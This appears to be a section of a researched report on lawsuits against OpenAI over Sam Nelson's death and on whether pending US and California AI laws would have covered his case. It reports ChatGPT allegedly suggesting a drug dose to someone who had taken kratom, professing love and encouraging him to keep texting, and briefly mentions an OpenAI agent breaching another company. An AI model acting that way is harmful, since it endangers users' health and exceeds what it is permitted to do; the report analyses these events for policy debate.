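By June 2026, The Next Web had counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI. Most of those in the coordinated group concern psychological harm, including suicide and delusions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that they apply traditional product liability theories to a new technology.

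The Nelson suit has more in common with a smaller group of cases about medical advice. In July 2026, a Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him also accused OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Bowen Wan's parents made the same accusation in October, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. A ruling on that theory in any of the three cases would matter to the others, even if it were not binding.

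State governments have brought a different kind of case. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each suing in their own state's courts. The eight states use the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while its products caused harm. Their examples include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data.

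A state accusing a company of deceiving consumers does not usually have to prove that a particular person died because of it, so it can avoid the question of what Nelson would have done without ChatGPT's advice. A state victory would not decide whether OpenAI owes his family anything. It could still help them if it made OpenAI's safety records public, because they need similar evidence to show what the company knew before May 2025.

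## What legislation did she ask for, and would it have covered her son's case?

Turner-Scott asked Congress for AI safety legislation, but the press accounts of her appeal do not name a bill. Of the main federal proposals, the AI LEAD Act comes closest to covering her son's case, because it would let people of any age sue an AI company over a defective product. Most of the others are meant to protect children, regulate companion chatbots or prevent catastrophes, whereas Sam Nelson was an adult who asked a general-purpose chatbot about drugs. Congress had apparently passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

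### What she asked for

NDTV's summary frames her appeal as a question about who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice. Mathrubhumi's summary covers what ChatGPT allegedly told Nelson but not what Congress should do about it. Neither mentions a bill, a sponsor or a specific rule. Turner-Scott may have named a bill during the session, but these summaries don't show that she supports any particular one.

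Her question suggests that she wants a liability law, which would make a company pay for harm without specifying how it must build its product. She might also support a law requiring what her side seeks in the lawsuit: firm refusals on illegal drugs, an automatic end to conversations in a medical crisis, and independent testing of ChatGPT Health.

Congress could turn these demands into general rules on safeguards, testing and outside supervision, but they might not all work as legislation. A court order would bind only OpenAI, while a statute could also apply to a chatbot that an addiction clinic built for its patients. It would make little sense for that chatbot to refuse every question about illegal drugs.

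### The main federal proposals

A few days before Turner-Scott's appeal made the news, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Nelson's case concerns both consumer protection and restrictions on AI developers, which the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists in separate sections.

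#### Developer liability

Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025, about two weeks after Hawley chaired the hearing with the bereaved parents. As introduced, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. A developer could be liable for designing a system without reasonable care, failing to warn of a danger, breaking an express promise about the system, or releasing it with a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

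Most of these grounds overlap with the family's claims under California law. The biggest difference is that a court would no longer have to decide whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

A House Democrat has also proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would do less, because it would stop companies from using Section 230 as a defense against claims about generative AI but would not create a new right to sue. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it as S. 1993 in 2023, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. According to Akin, Blumenthal warned in September 2025 that existing proposals, including this one, might not be enough to protect children from chatbots.

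#### Chatbot safety

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062) in October 2025. As introduced, it would make chatbot companies verify their users' ages and ban them from offering AI companions to minors. It would also create criminal penalties for offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

One part of the GUARD Act would help adults too. It would require chatbots to tell every user, at the start of a conversation and at intervals during it, that they are not human and do not provide medical services.

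Blumenthal also suggested adding chatbot protections to the Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1748), which would give online platforms a duty of care toward minors. More chatbot bills followed in July 2026 (Constantin, *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, 2026).

#### The most capable models

By September 2026, Congress was paying more attention to frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, publicly warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

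Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar responded with the most sweeping bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Barrett (2026) reported its launch on September 23 in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a more modest bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only option with a chance before 2027 and expected the senators to introduce it as early as mid-September. Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, so the bill was probably not designed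 to address bad medical advice.

In the House, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte had an AI transparency bill. Trahan described existing federal governance as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", as quoted by Whitford (2026) in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*. She and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer also led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders for immediate action. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced the appeal on September 16, a day or so before Turner-Scott testified.

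Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, Lau and colleagues report. The Senate usually fast-tracks a bill by unanimous consent, which lets it pass the bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz blocked the Section 230 bill this way in December 2023, although Hawley, a fellow Republican, had asked for it to pass. A blocked request therefore doesn't show that a majority opposed the bill.

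The four proposals with the clearest terms differ mainly in whom they protect and who could take a company to court.

| Proposal | Whom it protects | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Anyone an AI system harms | Reasonable care in design, adequate warnings and no unreasonably dangerous defects | Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general |
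| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Mainly minors | Age checks, no AI companions for minors, and regular notices to all users | The US attorney general and state attorneys general |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993, lapsed) | People with a legal claim over AI-generated content | Nothing new, but it removes a defense | Anyone who can already sue |
| Sanders-Casar bill | The general public | A permanent ban on superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

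### Would they have covered Sam Nelson?

None of these bills would normally decide the family's lawsuit, because courts presume that a new law applies only to later conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A fairer test is whether each would have covered Nelson's case if it had become law before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

#### A general-purpose chatbot

The AI LEAD Act defines AI systems broadly enough that it would have covered ChatGPT. The GUARD Act's notice requirements would also have applied to ChatGPT, but the act's strictest rule applies only to AI companions, which it defines as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.

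ChatGPT is hard to classify under a definition like this. OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, and Nelson first used it for homework. Later, it wrote that it loved him and that he was never alone. ChatGPT may fall outside a law that defines companion chatbots by what the company designed them to do, but Nelson's logs would be good evidence that it was a companion if the definition depends on how a chatbot behaves with users.

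McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that tech companies are trying to shape state safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. Her story features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. An exemption for general-purpose assistants could leave out the product Nelson used, even if he used it much as other people use a companion chatbot.

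#### A 19-year-old user

Laws for minors would not have covered Nelson at any point while he was asking about drugs. The Kids Online Safety Act, for example, lists the use of narcotic drugs among the harms that platforms must try to prevent, but it defines a minor as someone under 17. Nelson was 17 when he first used ChatGPT, for schoolwork.

Age verification would not have helped him either, because it would only have confirmed that he was an adult.

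To answer Nelson's last question safely, ChatGPT needed to avoid suggesting a sedative to someone who had taken kratom. That rule doesn't depend on a parent's permission, and it makes as much sense for adults as for children. There are good reasons to treat adults differently in other cases, because they can consent to risks that children can't, and many users would find it intolerable if a company second-guessed every adult's choices.

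The AI LEAD Act avoids this problem because it protects anyone a product harms. A user's age might affect how obvious the danger was to them, but an adult could still sue under it.

#### Drug advice

Many chatbot rules concern suicide, self-harm and sexual content. A company could follow all of them and still give Nelson the same answer, since he was trying to avoid an overdose.

Bills about catastrophic risk would exclude Nelson's case for a different reason. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day as the House liability draft, Law360 reports. Laws of this kind often set a threshold of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, usually from a single incident, and one overdose would fall far below that. Bad drug advice could kill many people without meeting a single-incident threshold, because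 the deaths would occur in separate incidents.

The Sanders-Casar bill's ban would not have covered GPT-4o, which was far from superintelligent. The new department the bill would create might have covered it if Congress had given the department power over ordinary chatbots. Such a regulator could collect reports of dangerous medical advice from many users and act before any one family had enough evidence to sue.

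Under the GUARD Act, ChatGPT would have repeatedly told Nelson that it did not provide medical services. He might have seen this notice many times during the long conversation about cough syrup. The notice would have challenged his belief that ChatGPT "had to be right", but people learn to ignore notices they see every day. It also wouldn't have stopped ChatGPT from suggesting a dose in the next line.

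The AI LEAD Act would have covered ChatGPT's advice to Nelson even though the bill doesn't mention drugs. It would have given his family a clearer right to sue, and a jury would have decided whether OpenAI's design was reasonable and whether it caused his death. Causation would have been as hard to prove as it is in the current lawsuit, because the bill would not have given the family better evidence of what Nelson would have done without ChatGPT.

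#### A model already on the market

The demand for testing before release addresses the family's allegation that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o. But Nelson died more than a year after the launch, and OpenAI had updated the model several times by then. A law that required tests only for new models could have missed an update that made an existing model more dangerous, so Congress would need to define which updates require new tests.

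The tests would also have to resemble how people use the product. If testers had asked one drug question from a new account with no saved memory, they might have seen only a safe answer, like the first one in the May 17 conversation.

A liability law has an advantage here because it gives a company a reason to fix a problem whenever it discovers one, rather than just a fixed list of tests to pass. But a company may decide that paying occasional damages is cheaper than fixing the problem, so regulators sometimes need the power to order a dangerous product off the market.

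The European Union already has such a power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). No US agency has an equivalent power specifically for AI models. With one, a US regulator, rather than OpenAI, could have decided when to end the sale of GPT-4o, but only if the regulator knew about the drug advice. Turner-Scott did not discover that advice until after her son's death.

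### California's new laws

A week before Turner-Scott's appeal, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two packages of bills, one on AI that included SB 813 and one on child safety that included SB 1119. His office announced the first on September 9 and the second the next day. Nelson lived and died in California, so these laws are a natural comparison.

SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's family had campaigned for chatbot protections in the state. Under the law, Lau and colleagues report, companies that run companion chatbots must have protocols for users in crisis, offer controls for parents, and let independent auditors check how safe their products are for children.

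Whether SB 1119 would have covered ChatGPT depends on how it defines "companion chatbot". An earlier California law, SB 243 of 2025, uses the term for a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. If SB 1119 has the same definition and exemption, the family could argue that ChatGPT qualifies because it remembered Nelson, spoke to him affectionately and encouraged him to keep texting. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that he used it only for productivity.

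Even then, most of SB 1119 would not have covered him. Parental controls would not have applied to a 19-year-old, and auditors looking at child safety would have had no reason to test adult accounts. The crisis protocols are more likely to have helped if they protect adults too, but a protocol for suicidal users might not have been triggered by a question about nausea.

SB 813 depends less on the user's age or the type of chatbot. It creates a state framework for certifying independent evaluators of AI, and a related law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. Independent evaluators could have tested how GPT-4o answered questions about combining drugs and how it behaved in long conversations, which OpenAI admitted were a weak point.

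Certifying evaluators increases the supply of trustworthy testers, but it doesn't by itself require a company to test its drug advice or to change the product after a bad result. The benefit depends on what the evaluators test and who has to act on their findings.

An early version of SB 813 could have made the family's lawsuit harder to win, because it offered developers with a safety certificate a defense against some injury lawsuits. If OpenAI had held a certificate, it could have used that defense against the negligence claims, even if the certifiers had never examined medical advice. Any federal law built on certification would raise the same issue.

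Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers from replacing mental health workers with AI. California has rules about how an AI presents itself, including the earlier law against chatbots posing as licensed professionals, but no clear rule against a general chatbot suggesting a drug dose.

### The case against a new federal law

The best argument against new legislation is that courts can already handle cases like this one. The family is suing under ordinary California law, and judges can adapt old rules to a new product as they learn more about it. A statute written in 2026 could be out of date within a year. States can also use their existing powers. Lau and colleagues report that Florida, for example, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

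But lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, and many families cannot find a lawyer or cannot face months of reading a dead relative's messages. Companies can also settle, as they did in Megan Garcia's case, before an appeals court sets a rule others can rely on. Nearly seven months after Turner-Scott sued, no ruling in her case is known. A federal law could at least establish whether an AI system is a product, so each family wouldn't have to argue the point again.

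Existing medical regulation doesn't fill these gaps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device, but its authority depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. OpenAI says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that disclaimer may help keep a general chatbot outside the FDA's rules, even when millions of people ask it medical questions.

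A new federal law could also make matters worse if it set a weak national standard and overrode state claims, which could leave a family with no case. Companies would prefer one national standard to fifty different ones, and there is a reasonable argument for that. The AI LEAD Act, as introduced, would let states keep stronger protections, and this may matter more for Turner-Scott than any new duty in a federal bill.

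#### Access to health information

Fear of lawsuits could make companies block far too many answers. If every wrong answer could lead to a large verdict, the cheapest policy would be to refuse all medical questions. Under that policy, a chatbot couldn't explain a prescription label to someone who can't reach a pharmacist at night, or tell a frightened person that a friend's symptoms are an emergency.

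This objection is strong against a ban on discussing drugs but weaker against the AI LEAD Act. Under a rule of reasonable care, a company would not be liable for every mistake, and a jury could count the value of good health information in the product's favor. Congress could also protect accurate warnings and advice to seek emergency help, which would give companies even less reason to refuse the answers most likely to save someone.

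#### The burden on small developers

Small companies often can't pay for the auditors, lawyers and months of testing that large companies can, so a law meant to restrain OpenAI could protect it from competitors. Congress could exempt companies with few users or little revenue, which would make sense for costly audits.

Exempting small companies from liability would be harder to defend, because a small company's health chatbot could run on GPT-4o and give users the same sort of advice that Nelson received. The company's size would not make the harm any less serious. It would be fairer to divide responsibility between OpenAI, which trained the model, and the smaller company, which decided how to use it.

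#### Free speech and privacy

The First Amendment would be a bigger obstacle to a ban on particular kinds of drug information than to a general product safety rule. Courts would also have to consider whether the GUARD Act's notices force companies to deliver the government's message.

Age checks would also require adults to prove their age before using a chatbot. Some would have to hand over identification before asking private questions about addiction, pregnancy or mental illness, and those who feared exposure might not ask. Age checks would not have helped Nelson, so his case does not justify these drawbacks.

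#### Voluntary commitments

President Trump preferred to let the industry regulate itself. In September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and pledged that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On September 29 he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings.

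Founders and investors at a technology conference in San Francisco were "ebullient" about the White House's approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Others in the industry wanted the federal government to do more. Two weeks before the accord, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported that technology leaders were urgently warning of AI's potential harm while the government was in no hurry to act. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules.

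Voluntary commitments can take effect sooner than legislation, but a company that puts its schedule first can break them. Companies do sometimes hold back a product, as OpenAI did when it announced on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But a New York Times report the next day, which Lau and colleagues summarize, described OpenAI executives dismissing staff concerns about lax supervision of tests because they wanted to release models on time. Turner-Scott and Scott make a similar allegation about GPT-4o.

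The accord would have covered OpenAI, but it is about frontier model safety, and its main terms do not single out medical or drug advice. An auditor could choose to test for such advice, but even if the auditor found a problem, Nelson's family could not use the accord to make OpenAI fix it or pay damages.

Cooperation between companies also has legal risks. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow their development, four paying chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing the two companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A rule that applied to every company would be less exposed to this objection, because companies would be following the law instead of an agreement with competitors.

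### Where matters stand in December 2026

Lau and colleagues wrote on October 1 that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress. Two months later, the federal government was still relying mainly on the accord. On December 3, the White House gave the six companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

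At a House hearing on AI, Rep. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, called for stronger federal oversight and cybersecurity measures, according to her office's press release *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026), published on December 2. She also raised protections for workers and communities, and questioned Trump's involvement in a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. The press release's summary does not mention chatbots that give medical advice.

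Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start the legislative process over. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate, since Durbin did not run for reelection.

#### Hearings and subpoenas

Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, so they will be able to schedule official hearings. Turner-Scott could then testify under oath and on the official record, and members of both parties could question her.

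They will also gain subpoena power. Many House committees let the chair issue subpoenas without the minority's agreement. Senate committees set their own rules, and some require either the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote, which a united majority can win.

A subpoena could give Congress more information about OpenAI. In September the company told Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, another House Democrat, that it was building an automated shutdown system. But according to The Next Web, it did not give them the logs of a July incident in which one of its AI agents breached another company. A subpoena could require OpenAI to hand over those logs. It could also cover the company's safety tests of GPT-4o, its internal reports of dangerous drug advice and its reasons for withdrawing the model, which would bear directly on Turner-Scott's question about responsibility.

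A company can still resist a subpoena. The House could vote to hold its executives in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to prosecute. The House could also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take months or years. OpenAI would probably negotiate over the documents first, since a public fight would be awkward for a company that has asked Congress to regulate it.

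#### Votes

In September, House Democrats could only ask Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported. From January, Democrats will set the House calendar and can pass a bill there with a simple majority.

The Senate will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats will need Republican support, and a single senator can still block a request for unanimous consent. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. McDaniel (2026) noted in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI development, but that regulation might not come quickly.

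Developer liability may have better prospects than one would expect from the party numbers, because Hawley, a Republican, has supported it since 2025. Democrats also have to choose among their own ideas, which range from a transparency law to a permanent ban on superintelligence. A bill about the most capable models could pass with votes from both parties without helping an adult who gets dangerous drug advice from an ordinary chatbot.
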